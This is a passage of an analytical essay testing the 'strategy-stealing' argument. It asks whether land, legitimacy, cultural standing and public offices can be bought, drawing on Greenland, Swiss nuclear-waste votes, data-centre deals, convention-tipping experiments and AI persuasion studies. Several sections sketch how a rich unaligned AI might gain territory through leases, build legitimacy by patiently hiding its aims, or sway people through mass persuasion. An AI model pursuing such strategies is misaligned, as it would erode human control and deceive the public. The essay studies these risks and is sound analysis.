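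President Trump relied more on threats than on money. In January 2026 he threatened to take Greenland by military force and announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him (Outlook India, *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish*, 2026). Greenland has about 57,000 inhabitants and far fewer resources than the United States. Its prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, told reporters in May, "We are not going to cede sovereignty" (Hindustan Times, *Bases, missiles and minerals*).

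Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed the *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* in New York on 22 September. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik, its existing base in the northwest, and add defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig on terms that all three accept. It can also propose more. If a joint committee cannot agree on a proposal within 90 days, the talks move up to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The clause does not let the United States decide alone. However, the requirement of "mutual agreement" applies to "implementation details", so the parties could argue about whether Denmark may refuse a base.

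Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, and Denmark's did so on 19 November by 109 to none. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh reported the tallies in *Greenland thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Đan Mạch và Mỹ* (2026) and *Đan Mạch thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Mỹ và Greenland* (2026). The agreement takes effect once the United States receives formal notice of both ratifications. Trump has since told reporters that "we got Greenland". According to Outlook India, a Danish official replied that under the agreement Greenland is part of the Kingdom of Denmark.

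The United States did get more secure use of Greenland and a way to keep rivals out. It already had wide military access under a 1951 agreement. A State Department official quoted by Hindustan Times described the new access and basing rights as permanent, even if Greenland becomes independent. Only NATO members may set up military installations there, and adversaries face limits on investment in sensitive sectors. The Pentagon also plans to spend $250 million to $500 million on construction at Pituffik, according to Interfax's *США подготовили программу расширения военного присутствия в Гренландии стоимостью $500 млн*, which cites documents that Newsweek obtained. The money will pay for hangars and maintenance buildings on land that remains Danish.

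The Alaska and Greenland cases suggest that price is not the main obstacle to acquiring territory. Territory can be bought when whoever has the authority to give it up wants to sell, and Greenlanders have a say that the inhabitants of Alaska never had. Greenland is an imperfect test of what money can buy, however, because Trump boasted that the deal came at "NO COST".

In the strategy-stealing argument, the difficulty of buying territory mostly favours whoever already holds it. Humans hold all of it now, and a rich unaligned AI might find a country as hard to buy as the United States did. But it might not need one. If it wanted space for data centres and a guarantee against interference, it could get much of that from leases and a few restrictions on its competitors, which is roughly what the United States got. The protection is also uneven, because most of Christiano's 99 groups would have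 no territory of their own. If the AI gained control of even one government, a group with equal wealth could not simply do the same.

### The forest beside the city

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has used an analogy about land to explain why loyal AI representatives might not be enough to protect people. Monkeys live in a large, valuable forest next to a city where humans do all the important business. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them, but other humans, companies and governments care about their own growth and security. The representatives see the danger, but they can't always take part in creating wealth as well as independent humans can, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government make enormous bids for forest land or impose enormous taxes on it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell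 their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

High bids alone would not take the forest from the monkeys, because they can refuse to sell. On George's reasoning, the city's growth should make them rich, since they hold title to land in an excellent location. But the city controls the territory and can tax them. Suppose the forest is worth $1 million, the annual tax is 1% of its value, and the monkeys earn $15,000 a year selling fruit. They can pay the $10,000 tax. If the city grows until the forest is worth $10 million, the tax rises to $100,000 while the fruit still brings in $15,000. The monkeys are then ten times as rich on paper, but they have to sell or lease out part of the forest every year to pay the tax.

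After the sale, the monkeys go broke only if their income falls behind their rent. Suppose they have $1 million in a fund that returns 5% a year, and their rent is $20,000 in the first year. If the rent rises by 3% a year, the fund can pay it forever. If it rises by 6%, the fund runs out in the 43rd year. Land is not essential here, since the same thing would happen with energy or any other necessity whose price rose with the incomes of richer buyers. A broad index fund would normally share in the growth that pushed rents up, so there must also be a reason the fund lags, such as heavy taxes or a city whose most profitable businesses never sell shares.

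Duvenaud offered this as the closest simple analogy he had found and invited people to point out where it fails. It differs from Christiano's case in one important way: the monkeys own the forest but not the city, while humans with 99% of all resources would start out owning both and would set the taxes. The analogy convincingly describes what could happen to people who had already lost their lead in producing wealth and their control of government, but it explains little about how they would lose that control.

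Owners may not even be paid for their land. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* notes that farming societies took land from nomads by force, and describes the enclosure of common land in England as another case of force. It concludes that people trample property rights when the potential efficiency gains are large enough. Enclosure is a more complicated example, because much of it went through Parliament, in thousands of separate acts. Many commoners lost the use of land because other people could change the law. Large landowners were well represented in Parliament, and often kept their estates and collected higher rents. So enclosure is better evidence that property is unsafe for people without political power than that it is unsafe for everyone.

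### Room in space

Land on Earth may seem unimportant if industry can expand into space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and most of the total in Christiano's argument is in distant stars. Who owns a harbour hardly matters on that scale. Expansion might even save the forest, since factories would have less reason to bid for it if they could get energy and materials more cheaply elsewhere.

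This argument is stronger on the total than on who gets it. If the first to reach a star can keep it, a lead of a few years could decide who owns it. The earliest launches will depend on factories, power supplies and launch sites on Earth, where location still matters. A race would also favour an AI with settled goals over people who want time to decide on theirs. People who stay on Earth will still need somewhere to live, and a claim on a distant galaxy will help them pay for housing only if someone nearby is willing to buy it.

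Some locations in space are also better than others, such as orbits with constant sunlight or craters with ice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty there, and no settled system exists for granting titles. People who stayed behind to decide what they wanted would therefore have no legally enforceable claim against the first arrivals.

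## Legitimacy: why consent is hard to buy

Legitimacy is acceptance, by the people affected, that someone has the right to decide. Greenlanders, for example, have a say in who governs them because Denmark and many other governments accept that the decision is partly theirs. Legitimacy is very useful to a government because it can collect taxes and enforce laws without having to police every household.

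The German sociologist Max Weber called a ruler legitimate if the people he ruled, and the officials who carried out his orders, believed he had a right to command. Philosophers more often use the word to mean a justified right to rule, whatever anyone believes. A dictator who controls the schools and newspapers may convince nearly everyone that he has such a right when he doesn't, and an elected president may still have it after the army has driven her into exile.

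Weber's sense of legitimacy is the relevant one for the strategy-stealing argument, because the argument is about what each side can do, and what people will do for a ruler depends on what they believe. Whether their beliefs are correct matters for judging the future that results. But people who believe a ruler has the right to rule usually think they have good reasons, so they may stop believing it if they learn that he paid for his support.

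### Why an open purchase can fail

In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax, the Roman emperor they protected, and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won with an offer of 25,000 sesterces per guardsman. According to Cassius Dio, a historian who was a senator at the time, crowds insulted the new emperor in the street. Several generals rebelled, and the Senate sentenced Julianus to death 66 days into his reign, as one of the rebel armies approached.

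The payment was not unusually large. Marcus Aurelius had given the guardsmen 20,000 sesterces each when he came to power in 161, and he reigned for nineteen years. But he was the previous emperor's adopted heir, so the money looked like a gift from a rightful ruler, while Julianus had little else to support his claim. Julianus also had the weaker army, so his unpopularity was not the only reason he fell.

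People's acceptance of an authority depends partly on how it came to power. Payment gives them a reason to go along with a decision, but no reason to think that the payer had the right to make it. It can even be evidence against that right, because it suggests that the payer could not have won agreement otherwise. The losers of an election accept the winner partly because the votes show what people wanted. A vote that a candidate has bought shows only that the voter wanted the money. (Campaign spending is less direct and raises other questions.)

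Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social theorist, gave a more general account of such failures in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argued that some states come about only as by-products of actions that people take for other reasons. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and someone who is obviously trying to impress people doesn't impress them. Elster also argued that taking part in politics may educate citizens, but only if they take part in order to decide something. A government that held a public consultation purely to make people accept its plans would have the same problem if they found out why it was asking, though they might never find out. Elster allowed that people can sometimes produce such states indirectly, as an insomniac does by taking a sleeping pill.

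A society can also forbid a purchase that would otherwise be possible. The American political theorist Michael Walzer listed fourteen of these "blocked exchanges" in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), including the sale of votes, public offices and court verdicts. Which exchanges are blocked changes over time. During the American Civil War, the Union's draft law of 1863 let a man pay $300 to avoid service. The payments made conscription itself less acceptable. Resentment of them helped to set off riots in New York that killed more than a hundred people, and Congress withdrew the option for most men the next year.

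Such rules help protect a human majority against a rich unaligned AI, as long as people can detect secret purchases. But they also stop a rich human group from simply buying the standing that another group already has.

### Payment and consent to nuclear waste

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists doubted this because they assumed that a payment simply adds to people's other reasons for acting. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested the claim on Swiss residents who lived where a nuclear waste repository might be built.

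Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, set out the reasoning as a small model. A person chooses how much to contribute, $P$, by weighing the benefits $B$ against the costs $C$. An outsider then intervenes with a payment or a penalty of size $E$. The person's best choice $P^*$ changes by:

$$\frac{dP^*}{dE}=\frac{B_{PE}-C_{PE}}{C_{PP}-B_{PP}}$$

The denominator is positive because each further contribution costs more and brings less benefit. $C_{PE}$ is the effect of the payment on the cost of contributing a little more. It is normally negative, which makes people contribute more. $B_{PE}$ is the effect on the benefit, which economists usually assumed to be zero. If payment spoils the satisfaction of doing one's duty, $B_{PE}$ is also negative, and if it is larger in size than $C_{PE}$, people contribute less than they would without payment. Frey and Jegen expect this when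 people feel the payment is an attempt to control them.

In the survey, from spring 1993, interviewers asked 305 people whether they would permit the repository in their community. Of these, 50.8% agreed, 44.9% were opposed and the rest did not care where it went. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. The offer was 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs per person per year, depending on the respondent. The middle amount was nearly a month's income for the median household. Support fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. In a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a post on the blog Solving for Pattern.

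The drop is striking, but the design allows other explanations. The same people answered both questions, so some may have reacted to the contrast between them. Others may have taken the offer of money as a sign that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought. Also, nobody was going to be paid on the basis of their answer.

A German experiment avoided the first of these problems. Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, randomly assigned survey respondents to groups and asked them to vote in an imaginary referendum on new power lines in their neighbourhood. Some were told that their community would receive money for nature conservation, others that their own household would be paid, and a control group was told nothing about money. The analysis covered 6,568 people.

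| Yearly payment per household | Yes votes if the community gets it | Yes votes if the household gets it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Only household payments of €100 and €250 produced statistically significant drops, of about five percentage points each. These drops were far smaller than in the Swiss survey, though the sums were also smaller. None of the six offers produced a significant increase, so the results still suggest that consent is hard to buy. Simora could not tell whether the payments weakened people's public spirit or made the power lines seem more harmful.

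American studies of nuclear waste sites also suggest that payment does little to win consent. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, found that offering Nevadans a yearly payment did not significantly reduce their opposition. Trust in the Department of Energy mattered more. Frey and Jegen also describe a survey of 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania, where a developer had invited townships to volunteer for a repository and none did. Tripling the payment lowered supervisors' willingness to support the project by 11 percentage points, after adjusting for the greater public support they expected the extra money to bring.

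However, the Swiss village that would have lived with the waste did vote to accept it in return for payment. In 1994 Wolfenschiessen, in the canton of Nidwalden, signed an agreement that would bring it 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, and its voters approved the deal that June, according to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% voted to host the company that would build and run the site. Some villagers may have disliked the payment, but it clearly did not destroy consent. The money would have gone to the village rather than to individuals, which fits Simora's finding that payments to households did more harm.

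The waste company had won over the villagers, whom it paid most, but they did not have the final decision. Nidwalden had changed its constitution in 1990 to give the canton's voters a say, according to Nagra, the Swiss nuclear waste organisation. In 1995, 52.5% of them voted against the project, even though the agreement promised the canton's electricity company free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year. In 2002, 57.5% rejected a smaller test project, NEI Magazine reported, while Wolfenschiessen was again in favour.

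### Local consent to data centres

Companies building AI data centres now face the same problem in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* cites a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby, nearly half of them strongly. Many developers therefore offer community benefits agreements, contracts that promise money or protections in return for local support. The trade publication Capacity describes one worth $169.9 million to the host community over 25 years.

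Such offers sometimes succeed. In Arizona, the Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 for an agreement with Beale Infrastructure, the developer of a complex called Project Blue. The agreement included $15 million in community investments, the Arizona Daily Star reported. That is about 0.4% of the $3.6 billion cost given in Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*. Union members spoke in favour of the project at the meeting, so the $15 million was not its only attraction. Residents had complained for months about water use, health risks and secrecy over which company would use the site, and the vote doesn't show that they changed their minds.

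Other offers failed, or won over only some of the people concerned. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that the developer QTS offered the village of DeForest, Wisconsin, new roads and sewers, money for emergency vehicles and a community solar project, but the deal did not go ahead. In Oklahoma, Google negotiated tax agreements and contributions to community projects with the city of Sand Springs, which had annexed the land for a data centre. Google also offered Osage County a few hundred thousand dollars a year. County commissioner Steve Talburt refused to sign nondisclosure agreements. He told Spotlight PA (2026) that when he and his colleagues pushed back on the payment, Google dropped the county from the tax deal. A contractor later asked Talburt what would smooth things over.

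A developer who wins over a town's officials can't be sure they will still have the power to decide on its next project, because voters can take that power away. Officials in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a $15 billion campus planned by OpenAI and Oracle. Opponents tried to recall the mayor and failed, but residents then voted two to one to restrict future projects, as Bisnow reported. The city now needs a public vote before it can give a certain kind of tax benefit to developers of projects above $10 million, according to the radio station 103.9 WVBO. Voters in Nidwalden similarly took a decision into their own hands.

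None of these disputes isolates the effect of money, since residents also cared about noise, water and electricity bills. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* concludes that some communities would not welcome a large data centre under any agreement, while others see a fair trade. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) is more hopeful, provided companies are open and residents help to shape the terms. Companies are often not open, and researchers for the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* had to file public records requests to obtain some of the contracts. Residents are likely to think worse of a payment they discover this way than of one they helped to negotiate.

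### How wealth gains acceptance slowly

Rich people and governments have nevertheless turned wealth into legitimacy many times, mostly by spending it on things people value for their own sake. A town may be more receptive to a company whose taxes have funded the local schools for twenty years than to a newcomer offering the same total all at once.

Lorenzo de' Medici recorded that his family, who were bankers in Florence, had spent 663,755 florins on buildings, charity and taxes between 1434 and 1471, or about 18,000 a year. They dominated the city for most of that time without a royal or noble title. The city threw them out in 1494, and they became its dukes only in 1532, almost a century after their rise began.

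Philanthropy can also fail to win consent. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for nearly 1,700 public libraries in the United States, but voters in Wheeling, West Virginia, turned one down in 1904 after unions campaigned against it. The unions had not forgiven the violence at his Homestead steelworks twelve years earlier.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *The Forms of Capital* (1986) that money can produce social obligations and prestige, but only through time and personal effort that make the exchange look like something other than a purchase. Handing a neighbour the price of the dinner she cooked you might insult her, while inviting her back a month later could start a friendship. Leaving the purpose of a gift unstated also makes the investment riskier, because the giver can't demand anything if the other person turns out to be ungrateful.

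This is a problem for copying a strategy even when both sides have the same amount to spend. If a rival has spent thirty years earning a city's trust, a group that starts today can't catch up by spending thirty times as much this year, because the haste would give away the purpose. Nor can 99 groups all become the accepted government of the same city. An unaligned AI might be good at this sort of conversion, since it could be patient and hide its aims well. But for now it would start far behind, because people accept human governments and may not accept an AI's right to rule however well it runs the hospitals. (It might also try to talk them round, which is a matter of persuasion more than payment.)

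### When states no longer need consent

Legitimacy is valuable to rulers because they depend on other people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could remove much of this dependence. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the paper follows the historian Charles Tilly in treating this need as a major reason states became more responsive to them. Even routine tax collection depends on most people paying without coercion. Dictators need cooperation too, because police officers and soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while someone overthrows the government.

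In rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI companies produced most of a country's income, its government could be in a similar position, and could also have automated police and surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that elections could continue but matter less, because the government would lose less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would not make the government dependent on its citizens again, and it would give the state a new hold over them because they would rely on it for their living.

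Suppose a country has 10 million taxpayers and each inspector can pursue 100 people a year. If 5% refuse to pay, the government needs 5,000 inspectors. If half refuse, it needs 50,000, so broad acceptance saves it 45,000 salaries. If AI does the same work at a hundredth of the cost, acceptance saves the equivalent of only 450 salaries, so citizens who are just as angry as before would cost the government much less.

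Even then, legitimacy would probably keep some of its value to a ruler. A government still needs willing staff for whatever work AI can't do, and a few engineers who refuse to run the power stations may be enough to stop it. And if two people claim to be president, somebody has to decide which of them controls the automated army, and that decision may depend on who they think has the right to it. AI could therefore reduce the number of people whose acceptance a ruler needs, perhaps from millions to a few dozen, and make most citizens' consent almost irrelevant.

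The strategy-stealing argument assumes that AI is intent-aligned. Such AI makes this more likely because it gives a ruler soldiers who won't refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Developers could build AI systems that disobey illegal orders, but those systems would not always do what their principal wants, so a ruler would have a reason to replace them.

People may also resist before any of this happens. *Why do we need social singularity* criticises gradual scenarios for describing a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. It argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. The vote in Port Washington is a small example of this resistance. The possibility of resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance works best while governments and companies still need the people who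 are resisting.

Timing therefore matters for people who own little and whose main influence is the ability to withhold consent. They can't save this influence for later, and one person acting alone can't get much for it. Together, they might exchange their cooperation for something more lasting, such as voting rights or shares in AI companies. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions who lacked it had fought or worked through the First World War, and the right was hard to take back because the state still needed them afterwards. A right that people won just before AI replaced them would not have that protection.

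In Christiano's division of the world's resources, someone with no property has no share, even if a strike by people like her could bring down a government. If AI made such strikes harmless, she would lose nearly all her influence even though humans' share stayed at 99%.

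## Cultural position and persuasion

Cultural position is the standing that leads others to adopt a person's or group's language, norms or ideas. It often accompanies wealth, but it can also give influence to someone who owns nothing. Money spent on adverts or a television channel directly buys attention, but people can pay attention to something without adopting it.

In 1934 the Chicago Tribune, published by Robert McCormick, began to print simplified spellings, which over the years included "frate" for freight and "thru" for through. McCormick had plenty of attention, since the Tribune was one of the best-selling papers in the United States, but few of its readers started writing "frate". In 1975, twenty years after McCormick's death, the paper gave up "thru" as well, explaining that it did not want to cause trouble between children and their teachers. Noah Webster had more success in the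 early nineteenth century with "color" and "center", partly because many teachers used his spelling book, though he could not get Americans to write "tung" for tongue.

Cultural position fails most of the tests for a flexible resource. The owner of a newspaper can sell it in a day, but nobody can sell the standing of the English language or transfer it to Danish. Standing is also usually limited to particular subjects, so patients who follow a doctor's advice on diet may ignore her views on tax. General trust is more flexible because people will listen to someone they trust on many topics, but that person may lose their trust by using it for something they dislike.

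### When a strategy only works for its own message

Two of the eleven failures that Christiano lists concern culture. One is that values change over time. His example is a sixteenth-century noble whose specific values cannot be carried forward. Wealthy English families, nobles among them, had tried to preserve theirs by endowing chantries, which paid priests to pray for the founders' souls. In 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries because it regarded such prayers as superstition, and the Crown took the endowments. A noble could pass on all his land without passing on his values, since he could not make his great-grandchildren want the prayers.

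This matters to the strategy-stealing argument because some values fade faster than others. Someone whose values happen to match what later generations believe gets a future he likes without doing anything, and the noble cannot copy that without giving up his own values. A family that tries to prevent the change by stopping its children from travelling or reading new books might lose its fortune, even if it keeps its creed.

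The other failure is that some values are easier to argue for than others. A human group can copy an unaligned AI's profitable business and keep the proceeds, but if the AI persuades people to adopt its values, copying its speeches would only win more people over to those values. The group can copy the AI's methods, such as how to find an audience and how long to talk, but it has to supply its own message, which may be less convincing.

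People who want to decide later what to do with the future are at a particular disadvantage in persuasion, because they are asking others to support something they can't yet describe. This disadvantage lasts only while human opinion affects what happens.

### Early luck in a music market

Two groups with equally appealing messages can end up with very different followings. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the download counts started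 at zero.

This gave the same songs eight separate histories. Each song's share of downloads among people who could not see others' choices provided a measure of its quality.

In all eight worlds, downloads were divided more unequally among the songs than when people chose alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts wrote in The New York Times Magazine in 2007 that one song ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. When Salganik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, the results became both more unequal and harder to predict. The researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

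False popularity can also become real. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity ranking of the songs and showed the result to new visitors. Most songs that falsely appeared popular went on to become popular, but the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs recovered. Someone who faked an early following could therefore gain a real one, at least for a product not much worse than its rivals.

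Luck alone does not invalidate Taylor's theorem, because the theorem is about averages. If a hundred equal groups, 99 human and one AI, each have the same chance of setting a norm for everyone, the human groups together have a 99% chance. But the AI has a 1% chance of deciding the whole matter, which is very different from deciding 1% of it. The average also doesn't show the advantage of an early start. A song with a thousand downloads is in a better position than an identical song released the next day, and the later song's owner cannot copy that head start.

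### How small a minority can change a convention

Conventions are a clearer case of a collective outcome than songs, because people benefit from using the same one as everyone else. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, classical stability analysis in economics suggests that a group changes its behaviour only if 51% of its members start the change. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fewer would be enough.

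Experimenters recruited ten groups of about 20 people and paid them to agree on a name for a person in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters joined in and always used a different one. Groups with a small share of confederates kept their name, but when confederates made up about 25% of a group, most of the others switched. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* adds that minorities could still change a group's name when the experimenters doubled or tripled the pay for agreeing on the established one.

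A model much cruder than Centola's shows how this can happen. Suppose that people meet at random and that each uses whichever name was more common among the last five they heard. A share $c$ of the group is committed and always uses the new name. If a share $x_t$ of the group uses the new name in one round, the share in the next round is:

$$x_{t+1}=c+(1-c)\,P(x_t)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the chance of hearing the new name at least three times in five:

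$$P(x)=10x^3(1-x)^2+5x^4(1-x)+x^5$$

With 25% committed, about 10% of the others hear the new name three or more times by chance and switch. This raises the total to 33%, so more people switch in the next round. The share then rises to 40%, 49%, 61%, 78% and 94%. With 15% committed, the same process stalls at about 20%. In this model, the minority wins over nearly everyone once its size passes the threshold, but very few people before that.

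So influence over a convention is far from proportional to numbers, but the majority in this model is unusually weak because its members just want to match each other and don't care which name they use. The majority can stop the minority by copying its commitment to one name. If another 25% of the group were equally committed to the old name, the model would drift towards an even split.

This defence would require people who want flexible influence to settle at least some questions earlier than they would like.

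### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with AI agents based on four language models. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last few rounds, and the instructions did not mention a larger group. Even so, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters eventually agreed on one.

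In a simpler version with only Q and M to choose from, agents from all four models had no significant preference on their first move, but their groups still settled on one letter more often than the other. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to their memories. With one model, an agent that had experienced two particular failed rounds chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the reverse experience chose Q only 45% of the time. These differences built up as the agents kept meeting.

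The researchers then added committed agents to groups that had already agreed. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with one model (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67% with another. Overturning the letter that groups tended to prefer took more committed agents than overturning the other. With one of the models, groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

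This asymmetry is a bigger problem for strategy-stealing than the low threshold. One minority could win while another of the same size, using the same tactics, failed because it promoted a different letter. Q and M are meaningless in this game, so neither letter was better for the agents, and testing one agent's first move would not have revealed the asymmetry.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the agents might have recognised a well-known game from their training data. They also considered it trivial for an agent to repeat a letter that had just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that repeating the first successful letter would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs begin with different letters. When they asked the models about the setup, every model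 took it to be a game between two players. They added that agents following a memorised script should not have given in to a committed minority.

The reply deals well with the claim that the results were trivial, but it leaves open how far the results apply to people. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention theoretical thresholds of 10% to 40%, and real cases in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off large changes. With a range that wide, 25% is a poor guide to how many people it would take to change a norm about, say, religion or marriage, on which many people already have firm views.

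### What AI persuasion can do

AI may make cultural influence much easier to buy. If an AI system can change people's minds in conversation, anyone with enough compute can try to persuade millions of people at once, without taking decades to build a reputation. This is the best reason to think influence over beliefs will become more like an ordinary resource.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people over 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

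| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by about 4 points.

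The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Compute can buy that speed, so turning compute into persuasion is cheap. The experiment paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. The AI wrote under 2,000 words in such a conversation, which costs pennies to generate.

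AI also did better when money was at stake. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

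The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. A trusted friend or an experienced politician speaking in person might be more persuasive than the debaters were. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and being good at persuasion does not give an AI access to an audience.

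### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

The strategy-stealing argument predicts that neither side of a dispute will gain much if both have equally good AI persuaders. The experiments did not test this directly, because each participant talked to only one persuader at a time. But they provide evidence on whether a rival could match the method, and whether some messages would keep an advantage even if the rival did.

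The 2025 study suggests that the method is easy to match. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and found that training a model with ten times as much compute added only about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because the company trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of at least twelve replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone can download improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

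A group with a hundredth of its rival's compute might therefore be nearly as persuasive in each conversation, but it could hold far fewer conversations. This limit would help a human majority against a small unaligned AI, provided the majority used its compute to argue back.

The evidence on messages is less reassuring. In the later study, the average number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the types of persuader, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. In the earlier study, instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. A position with many supporting facts, or many things that sound like facts, may therefore have an advantage over one that rests on an abstract principle. This is somewhat different from an advantage for simple messages, because a case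 with 37 claims is complex even if each claim is simple.

Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A persuader without scruples could therefore say more than one who checked everything first. But it isn't clear that lying itself helps much. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in the 2025 study to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A group might lose little by staying honest if it has plenty of facts on its side, but it would be at more of a disadvantage if it had few.

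Neither study shows how large the difference between messages could become. The debaters in the 2026 study picked the positions they expected to argue best, so positions that are hard to defend were probably missing. A better test would give the same AI to both sides, let each participant hear from both, and include questions where one side's case is much harder to explain.

Two campaigns with equal access to the same chatbot might still get different amounts of help from it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side of a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Companies that did this would gain influence without any cultural standing of their own, and neither campaign could do the same without building a comparable model.

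If persuasion fades as quickly as it did in these experiments, a small advantage for one message would level off. Suppose one side moves people 2 points further in every conversation, and 86% of any shift fades before the next one. The lead would never exceed about 2.3 points, however many conversations people have. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations work this way, and they might have a more lasting effect.

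A small lead could still matter a lot for a convention that is close to its tipping point. In the model above, a new name stalls if 15% of the group are committed to it but takes over if 17% are. A persuader who won over the extra 2% would change the name for everyone and could then stop persuading, because people would keep using the new name to match each other. A later rival with the same AI and budget would have to overturn an established convention, which is harder than changing one already close to tipping.

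## Institutional offices and voting rights

An institution, unlike a convention, gives named people the power to decide things for everyone in it. These people hold offices, which are positions whose powers come from the institution's rules rather than the holder's wealth. The president of the United States earns $400,000 a year and signs budgets of about $7 trillion. The president can't keep any of the budgeted money, and control over it passes to a successor on a fixed date.

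### Why an office is hard to convert

An office does badly on most of the six tests for a flexible resource. It can't be divided, because a country has only one president at a time. Christiano's 99 human groups could take turns, but with four-year terms the last group would wait 392 years. An office's power also can't be saved, because a president who leaves it unused for a term doesn't have more of it later.

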